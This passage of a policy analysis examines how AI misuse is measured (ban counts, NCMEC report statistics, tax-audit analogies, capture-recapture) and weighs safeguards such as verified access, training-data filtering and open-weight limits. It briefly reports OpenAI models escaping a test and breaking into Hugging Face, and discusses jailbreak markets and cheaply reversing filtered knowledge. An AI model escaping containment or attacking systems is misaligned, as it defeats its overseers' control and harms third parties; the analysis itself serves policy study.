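The formula treats each person as either on a hosted service or not, but many people use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an increasing number of cases in which people OpenAI had banned seemed to be using more than one. A group probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. Some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine an automated phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek.

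In the cases OpenAI found, foreign adversaries typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plan. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how such adversaries use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

Unmonitored use distorts how serious misuse appears more than it distorts how many misusers a company counts. Suppose a gang sends 10 planning questions to ChatGPT and 90 requests for malicious code to a local model. OpenAI may well ban the gang, in which case its ban count will be right, but it will have evidence only of the planning questions. If many gangs work this way, OpenAI's records will suggest that criminals use AI mainly for planning.

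A count of banned accounts can also give a very large operation the same weight as a teenager who asked for a virus. OpenAI banned one account belonging to a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports described a program with at least hundreds of staff. The program's posts that OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

### The jump in AI-related reports of child abuse

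The most widely misunderstood figures so far come from the American clearinghouse NCMEC. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports with a connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division alone submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC published this breakdown of the year's reports:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
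| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| AI connection, but role of AI unclear | 133,000+ |
| Users uploading a file and using prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
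| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

Amazon had been scanning its models' training data for matches with known abuse images, so these reports did not involve anyone misusing an Amazon model. None of the formula's variables N, h and d had to change for the total to rise by more than a million.

The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Most people had no way of knowing that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material until Bloomberg established it the following January. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies for a study of such material, traced the confusion to the reporting form in her *Letter to NCMEC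 about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies ticked the form's single "Generative AI" checkbox for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set.

Many of the reports may not have concerned abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately set its scanning threshold so low that it produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had only just learned this, and that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor the digital fingerprints needed to check them.

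Excluding Amazon makes the increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Total reports rose about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025. Subtracting Amazon's reports from the 2025 total alone leaves about 400,000, or six times the 2024 total. That comparison is unfair because Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked all of those as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to 400,000, or 11-fold. The true increase for everyone else is probably between six-fold and 11-fold.

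The count of more than 400,000 AI-linked reports still doesn't measure how much abuse material people make with AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material, but in about 80% of these, users applied AI to a file without a text prompt. The published categories, excluding Amazon's, add up to only about 330,000 reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, which would fit if the missing 70,000 or so were also unclear.

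The *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), from the child-safety institute Childlight, nevertheless cites an 8,411% rise in reports of "AI-generated CSAM globally" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). This is the increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025, so it excludes Amazon's 1.1 million. But the index describes every report with an AI connection as a report of AI-generated material, even though AI's role was unknown in about half of them. Childlight does caution that changes in reporting practices can look like a surge in such material.

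Companies ticked the AI box for material that wasn't AI-generated, but they also left a lot of AI-generated material unlabeled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received. The companies that submitted the reports had marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, although the form had included that option since October 2023. The same data can therefore greatly overstate one part of a problem and understate another.

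Legal changes can also increase reports without a matching rise in crime. A 2024 law required American platforms to report child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for abuse images. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC describes the higher number as a more realistic picture of the crime, not as a twelvefold increase in trafficking. OpenAI's reports also rose sharply, to about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to a Wired estimate cited by MediaPost. The number of offenders on its services is unlikely to have grown that much, so changes in what the company looked for or could detect probably account for much of the rise.

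The 2026 total could mislead in the opposite direction. NCMEC says Amazon's AI division improved its reports early in the year. If the improvement includes filing fewer useless reports, the total could fall by a million even if offenders' behavior doesn't change.

### Random audits and what they missed in tax data

A provider could measure its detection rate by closely reviewing a random sample of accounts and checking how many of the misusers its ordinary safeguards had already caught. In the example with 1,000 misusers, a perfect audit would let the provider estimate that 860 were on hosted services. It would also show that the ordinary safeguards caught 40% of the unskilled ones and 20% of the skilled ones.

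The audit would still overstate the share of misusers who are unskilled, because no audit of a hosted service can include people who don't use it. It would put that share at 88%, closer to the true 80% than the 94% in the ban figures.

Such audits would also be expensive and intrusive. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 accounts to find about ten misusers, and by chance they could easily find five or 15. The provider could get a more precise estimate by reviewing a larger share of suspicious accounts and adjusting the total to correct for this, but reviewers would probably still be reading mostly innocent people's conversations.

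Random audits can also miss the people who are best at hiding. The clearest measured example comes from American tax enforcement, where random audits missed evasion by the very rich. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 taxpayers whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited at random for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income, but they found only 0.6% unreported among the richest 0.01%.

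Other enforcement data contradicted that. From 2008, the government pursued Americans with hidden offshore bank accounts by obtaining records from foreign banks and letting people avoid prosecution if they came forward and paid penalties. Guyton and colleagues identified 187 people who first disclosed an offshore account between 2009 and 2011 and whom the IRS had already audited at random. The auditors had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases. This small sample leaves out anyone whose account an auditor had found earlier, since that person would have had nothing left to disclose. But the researchers found the same pattern when they compared all the random audits with the lists of people who had disclosed accounts. Nearly 7% of the richest 0.01% were on those lists, far more than the audits implied.

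Targeted audits provided another check. Each year the IRS audited about 17% of the richest 0.01% for particular reasons instead of at random, and auditors recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had been honest, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05%. When a partial count is larger than an estimate of the total, the estimate must be too low. AI companies could use the same test. If police arrested 50 skilled users of a service in a year, and the company's random audit implied that it had only 20, the audit would be missing some of them.

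IRS auditors also rarely examined the private businesses from which many rich people get their income. A separate set of random audits of one common type of business found that owners had left out about 20% of net business income.

Guyton and colleagues then estimated the missing evasion under cautious, middle and high assumptions. In the random audits alone, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of all unreported income. The corrections raised their share to 20.7%, 33.0% or 44.2%, but raised total unreported income by only 11% to 29%. The uncorrected audit results were therefore much more misleading about who evaded tax than about how much evasion there was.

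Ban figures could be wrong in the same way. Adding the 140 people on local models to the 860 on hosted services raises the number of misusers by only 16% but doubles the number of skilled ones.

Guyton and colleagues' suggested explanation for how the rich avoid detection also resembles a misuser's choice between hosted and local models. They assume that a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, for example to set up a shell company, to become less likely to be caught. The cost is about the same whether someone hides $50,000 or $50 million, so it is worth paying mainly for the rich. More frequent audits make concealment more attractive if auditors can't see through it. For a misuser, the fixed cost is the cost of running a good local model.

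The IRS already corrected for individual auditors' mistakes with detection-controlled estimation, which compares auditors' results to calculate what the others would have found if they had been as good as the best. The method assumes that the IRS assigns cases to auditors more or less at random and that the best auditors find everything. For 2008 to 2013, the correction raised estimated unreported income from 3.8% to 10.7% of true income. An AI company could compare its reviewers in a similar way to estimate how much misuse the weaker ones overlook. But even the best tax auditors almost never found offshore accounts, so the method couldn't correct for those. Likewise, it couldn't correct for misuse of models that people run on their own computers, because none of the company's reviewers can see those conversations.

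The comparison with tax has limits. The IRS starts with a list of people who file tax returns, and no equivalent exists for AI users. Guyton and colleagues also stress that they found flaws in the audit procedures of that period, not in random audits generally. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS in 2014, so later auditors had information that earlier ones lacked.

### Evidence from outside the providers

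Ban figures don't show how many misusers have left hosted services or what share of those who remain are caught. To estimate both, researchers need to find offenders in ways that don't depend on an AI company. They could, for example, study the devices that police seize. Suppose police trace 50 skilled fraudsters through bank records and examine their computers. If 25 had used hosted models, the hosted share is about 50%, and if providers had banned five of those 25, the detection rate is about 20%.

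A sample of fraudsters caught by police would have to come from cases that didn't begin with a provider's report, or it would overstate the share who used hosted AI. These fraudsters would also probably be less careful than those whom police never find. Someone who encrypts a disk or deletes a model might look like someone who never used AI.

Investigators can also work backward from an attack. After the Chinese user's status report mentioned a hashtag directed against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot and could look for posts its own models hadn't written. The campaign attracted almost no attention. Finding a campaign is much easier than identifying the model behind it. Investigators can seldom tell where malicious code or a well-written email came from unless its maker also leaves working files exposed.

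Surveys of victims don't require identifying offenders, so they could help show whether a fall in bans means misusers have stopped or moved to local models. Provided AI made a difference to the crimes, people should suffer fewer of them if misusers have stopped, but about as many as before if they have moved.

The effect of safeguards on total crime may be too small to detect. If a tenth of frauds involve AI and safeguards prevent 15% of those, total fraud falls by 1.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year change. Asking victims whether the offender used AI doesn't help much, since most can't know. Suitable surveys are also scarce. Of the 103 countries and territories in Childlight's index, only 22 had representative surveys covering both in-person and online sexual abuse of children, according to Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026).

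Analysts who search the internet for child sexual abuse images can count AI-generated ones regardless of which tool made them. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, which is about 2.8 times the 2025 average rate. A move from hosted to local tools would reduce the misuse a provider can count, but wouldn't by itself reduce the number of images analysts find. That number does depend on how much offenders share and how hard analysts look, and one person can produce hundreds of images.

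Providers could also estimate the number of misusers by comparing their lists of banned people. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them and later catch another 100. If ten of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population, so the lake has about 1,000 fish. If one AI company bans 300 people, another bans 200 and 30 people are on both lists, the estimated number of misusers is 300 × 200 ÷ 30, or 2,000.

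The calculation works only under several assumptions:

- The same people are misusing both services throughout the period.
- The companies can recognize a person who uses different names and accounts.
- A ban by one company doesn't make a ban by the other more or less likely.
- Everyone has roughly the same chance of appearing on a given list.

AI companies share information about threats, so the third assumption is doubtful. If tips from one company raised the overlap from 30 people to 60, the estimate would fall from 2,000 to 1,000. But people who use only one of the services reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

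Differences in skill cause another error. Suppose 800 unskilled and 200 skilled people all use both services, and each company independently catches 40% of the unskilled and 10% of the skilled. Each company bans 340 people, and 130 are on both lists. Multiplying the two ban counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 889 people instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, but the skilled estimate then depends on an overlap of only two people. One more person in the overlap would lower that estimate from 200 to 133, and one fewer would raise it to 400.

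Companies can sometimes recognize each other's misusers. In at least one case, according to Axios, OpenAI said that someone it had banned was the same person or group that Anthropic had described in a threat report. But estimating the number of misusers this way would require companies to compare their complete lists, which would mean sharing personal data about people, some of whom may have been wrongly banned. Even then, the estimate would miss people who use only local models, because they can't appear on either list.

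The prices of jailbreaks and stolen access keys may provide indirect evidence about people who misuse local models. Prices should rise when hosted services tighten their safeguards, but fall if customers leave for local models. Researchers would therefore need to track sales as well as prices. If sales fall, a higher price suggests that supply has shrunk, and a lower price suggests that buyers have left. Researchers would still have to find out whether those buyers had switched to local models or stopped misusing AI, which the sellers may not know either.

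## Where else safeguards could sit and who would bear the cost

Governments and AI companies have to choose safeguards without knowing how much misuse each one would miss. People who worry most about local models want limits on publishing weights, or safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, while those who think hosted safeguards are effective mostly want to tighten them. Every option also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and it can burden many lawful users even if it affects few misusers.

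### Showing ID for fewer refusals

Verified-access programs are meant to distinguish defenders from criminals, because the two groups often make the same requests. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access adds authorized break-in testing and exploit writing. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of either program.

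| For an individual | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Paid plan | Paid plan |
| Identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Government ID check |
| Sign-in | Multi-factor authentication | At least one physical security key |
| Newest models | Relaxed safeguards on Mythos 5.2 | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| If refused | Can reapply after seven days | Support staff cannot override the decision |

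The lower tier may give defenders little extra access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for the kind of requests defenders make when analyzing code or looking for flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access, so an independent researcher who passed every check gained half a percentage point in this test. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the Red tier, completed 95%. The test probably concentrated on requests that earlier models had tended to refuse, and Blue now also relaxes the safeguards on some GPT-6 models.

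These checks should deter someone who would misuse a model only if they could stay anonymous. They are less useful against people with a plausible career in security. The Changsha undergraduate who had interned at a security company might have looked like a reasonable applicant, and so might the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned bug bounties. OpenAI says it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

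The account-security rules address the theft of a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic requires members of its program to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in Defense Access. Under the seven-day rule, the stolen key that a ShinyHunters affiliate used for about three weeks would have expired within a week. The extra work falls on the customer's engineers, who have to change how their software logs in.

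### Students, independent researchers and poorer countries

Students learning security have a hard time qualifying for either program. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, and a beginner may not have done any. Both programs exclude free accounts, and OpenAI's applicants also need a security key that meets its technical requirements. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, which would help students whose teachers arrange it.

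Independent researchers fare better if their work is defensive. Anthropic opens its lowest tier to people who maintain free software or hunt for bug bounties, and aims to answer them within two days. Someone who writes exploits for a living has to join or start a firm. A small testing firm without recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements are sensible ways to recognize a real company, but they favor established firms.

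Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some individuals' Blue access because of its own technical error. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing approval after more than a month, reapplying as instructed and then being declared ineligible. Support staff told the user that they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one, so appealing to them could not help. A few complaints don't show how common this is.

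For researchers in poorer countries, access rules may be a bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its identity checks require an original document from a country on OpenAI's list. In April, after OpenAI limited a life-sciences model to "trusted" users, the Pakistani campaign group Digital Rights Foundation asked more broadly who decides which users are legitimate and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions (*Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns*, 2026).

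Belonging to a Western institution isn't always enough either. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programs that offer researchers access to leading models or computing power, and found that five admitted only certain types of institution. Most of these programs provide accounts or credits rather than relaxed safeguards, but they depend on similar paperwork. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a research group that included supervised students at an American university. The university required a review even of free AI tools, so Lavinda requested one. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket.

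Tighter safeguards can also push defenders toward local models. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face had to show a model the real attack commands to investigate, but the leading hosted services blocked the commands because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

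A verified account might have solved the problem, but many organizations won't think of applying until someone is already inside their network. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* supports giving defenders better models than the public gets, but notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in the companies' programs than big technology firms. It also warns that the defenders who need the models may not be able to afford to run them.

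### Safeguards inside the weights

None of these checks affects a local model. To reach people who run one, a developer has to change the model before publishing it, and the most promising way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained this way can reveal much less than one trained to refuse, which still contains the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one model on all the data and others on data from which software had removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in other areas. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject,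 over ten times as much as models that had received safeguards only after training.

Ten thousand steps of retraining cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The largest model lost much of its ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins but kept it for other proteins. Undoing this filtering took at most about $80 of computing time.

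Retraining the best open-weight models would cost more. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a model with nearly three trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the model O'Brien and colleagues used. If the cost rose in proportion, $50 of retraining would become about $22,000. This estimate is crude because large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Still, $22,000 would be too much for a small scammer but a minor expense for a ransomware gang.

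Newer methods might make removed knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also trained the model to get worse at medicine as it learned everything else. Restoring its medical knowledge to normal took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. They tested a small model and a harmless subject, so the method may work less well on a large model whose missing knowledge people have a strong reason to restore.

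Making a filtered model more expensive to restore matters less if one person can restore it and share the result, as people already do with uncensored models. Filtering would then stop beginners only until that copy appeared. It should work for longer when the missing material is hard to collect, as may be the case for some dangerous biology, than when the material is easy to find in libraries.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

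Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the published version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

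Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that learns how programs work also learns much about how they fail. The published Kimi still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though AISI found that neither could complete its hardest network.

If only one developer filters, its users also have a reason to switch. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Filtering would remove the same knowledge for attackers and for companies investigating break-ins, and either group could download DeepSeek if it found Kimi slightly less helpful.

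Filtering training data also creates a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use AI safety methods for censorship, points out that filtering can suppress any subject, and that users can't easily recover what a model never learned. A government could remove information about a massacre from a model's training data with the same tools that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove information about pathogens. Publishing a list of the subjects removed would make such abuse easier to detect.

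For hosted models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests combining filtering with verified access. The public would get a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which the developer could produce fairly cheaply by training the missing material back in. The filtered model would lack the information rather than refuse to give it. This would make it harder to jailbreak, but a student without credentials would be worse off because they couldn't get the answer by explaining why they needed it.

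### Model hubs, third-party hosts and rented processors

Most people find open-weight models through a few large sites. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations. It can take down models that break its rules, which prohibit sexual content involving minors. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a programmer had trained on posts from an offensive message board. But a model isn't illegal merely because it answers every question.

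Stricter rules would mainly affect people who look for models only in the most obvious place. A beginner might give up, but others could find copies elsewhere, as they did after one site deleted models for making sexual content depicting real people. The rules would also affect lawful users, including researchers who study how safeguards fail, novelists whose scenes a cautious model won't write, and security staff in Hugging Face's position.

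Rules for third-party hosts look more promising, since hosts can already log what their customers ask. Developers have some influence over hosts through their licenses. TechInformed reports that companies above a certain size must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3 as a service. Moonshot could use that agreement to require hosts to look for misuse and close accounts, much as OpenAI does. Many of the better-documented criminals in 2026 used open-weight models on other people's servers, so monitoring by hosts would bring more criminals under hosted safeguards without anyone having to change models.

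But the license exempts internal use, which covers a company running the model for its own staff and, in practice, anyone at home. The license is also only a contract, which a criminal host would ignore. Legitimate small hosts would have to pay for moderators and classifiers, and might leave the business to larger ones. Customers who chose a host because it kept no logs would lose their reason for using it.

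Cloud companies that rent out processors have less to monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that they verify their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The US Commerce Department has proposed requiring cloud providers to vet foreign customers because of hacking risks. But the paper is concerned with people who train the most advanced models, and running a model takes far less computing power. Eight rented processors are enough to run GLM-5.3, a tiny number compared with what a training run uses.

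A rule covering rentals that small would also have to cover university groups and start-ups. The cloud company would learn who rented the machine but not what they asked the model, so the rule would mainly help police after a crime. Under the American proposal, a start-up in Nairobi would face checks that one in Nevada would not.

### Measures that don't depend on the model

A software update protects against an attack whether Claude, a local model or a person wrote the attack. Defenses on the victim's side are therefore the only ones that apply to every misuser in the same way, including those nobody has detected.

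Faster patching is the clearest example, because attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox work only until users install the fix. But AI also adds to the work of patching. According to Uren, the maintainers of Linux disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, probably found with AI. That is almost 150 a day for system administrators to assess. A bank has a team for this, but a village clinic may have one part-time technician, so poorer organizations could face the extra work from better flaw-finding before they see any benefit.

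Some of the most damaging attacks don't require a new software flaw. Members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, talked companies' support staff into resetting or bypassing employees' login protection. Prosecutors link the group to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. Calling employees back on a known number would make this harder, but people who really have lost their phones would wait longer for help. Another hacker logged in to Romania's land registry with valid credentials and wiped its database and backups. A backup that the attacker couldn't reach would have limited the damage. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that attention to the most advanced models may distract from basic measures like these.

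Banks can stop fraud when a payment is made. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, 1,000 of them to scammers, and briefly holds those that look suspicious. If it catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly holds 0.5% of honest payments, it stops 600 frauds and delays about 5,000 honest customers, or roughly eight for each fraud stopped. Most would accept a phone call. The burden is heavier for people whose ordinary payments look unusual, such as migrants who send money abroad.

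Online platforms and police can act against the services that criminals share. German and American authorities disrupted 200 servers when they shut down Kratos, which rented out phishing kits, and Indonesian police arrested its developer. LG promised to remove apps from its television store that let strangers route internet traffic through viewers' homes, which criminals often do to hide their location. Removing such services hinders all their customers at once, whatever AI they use, but it doesn't stop someone who works alone and keeps the results private.

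Criminal law can, at least in principle, reach someone who runs a model privately on their own computer. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. If police found such a tool on a seized computer, they would not need to prove that its owner had made or shared an image. They would still need a reason to search the computer.

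The offense is workable because a tool designed for that purpose has almost no lawful use. Organizations that test models for this ability need protection from prosecution, and the government later proposed a system for authorizing them. A similar law for hacking tools would cause far more trouble, because an exploit-writing model is useful both to a gang and to the company it is attacking. A ban on possession would either criminalize defenders or require proof of what the owner meant to do with the model.

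### The dispute over open-weight release

People who would restrict open-weight releases point out that nobody can undo one, whereas the developer of a hosted model can quickly add a safeguard if the model proves more dangerous than expected. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with more testing for more capable models. It notes that, at present, one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes an equally capable one.

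Even a temporary restriction could be valuable. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to find flaws before an open-weight model could do similar work. The benefit depends on people installing fixes for those flaws within that time.

The arguments for open release vary in strength. Affordability is a good argument when the users are small companies or poor countries, though cheap hosted services provide much of the same benefit. Privacy requires control of the machine that runs the model, which mattered to Hugging Face because it didn't want to send sensitive data to another company. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. Brookings describes open access as a practical way for African countries to take part in AI safety research that they couldn't otherwise afford.

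Independence became a more concrete concern on June 12, 2026, when, according to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by suspending access for every customer. A hospital in Lyon that depended on the models would have lost them overnight because of a dispute in Washington, but it would have kept any open-weight model it had downloaded. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries further toward open weights, many of them Chinese.

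Restrictions can have motives besides preventing misuse. American officials threatened sanctions in July over accusations that Moonshot had copied American models, and closed-model companies would gain if their free competitors disappeared. Uren cites a report that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Beijing is reportedly considering export limits. Uren opposes an American ban on foreign models, but thinks neither government will long tolerate releases of ever more capable models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

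A ban on using Chinese models would be a poor safeguard against crime, because law-abiding companies would obey it while a ransomware gang would keep using its copy. Limits on what developers publish would also restrict the gang, but only for future models and only if both the United States and China applied them.

The value of both identity checks and limits on publishing model weights depends on how many misusers switch from hosted services to local models. Suppose tighter identity checks drive 100 misusers off hosted services and inconvenience 5,000 lawful users. If 20 of the 100 switch to local models, the checks stop 80 people and inconvenience about 63 lawful users for each person stopped. If 80 switch, the checks stop only 20, and the burden rises to 250 lawful users for each. Limits on publishing weights could do more when more people switch. They could affect at most 20 of these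 100 people in the first case and 80 in the second, and fewer if existing models already meet some of those people's needs.

If displacement proved large, supporters of tighter hosted access would have to concede that further checks mostly burden honest people. Defenders of open release would have to concede that each stronger open model does real harm through misuse, and that account bans on hosted services don't prove the problem is under control. They could still argue that restriction comes too late for models already published, and that the money would do more good if spent on patching and fraud controls.

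If displacement to open models proved small, people who want to restrict releases would have to give up the claim that open weights make hosted safeguards pointless. They could still make a narrower argument about rare disasters, since one group able to start an epidemic would matter more than thousands of scammers who gave up. People who object that enforcement falls on the unskilled and the poor would have to accept that it prevents a good deal of misuse instead of just moving it, even if it is unequal.

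Whatever its result, a study that followed banned users would miss offenders who used local models from the start, as many makers of child abuse images do. These offenders depend on open weights more than almost anyone.
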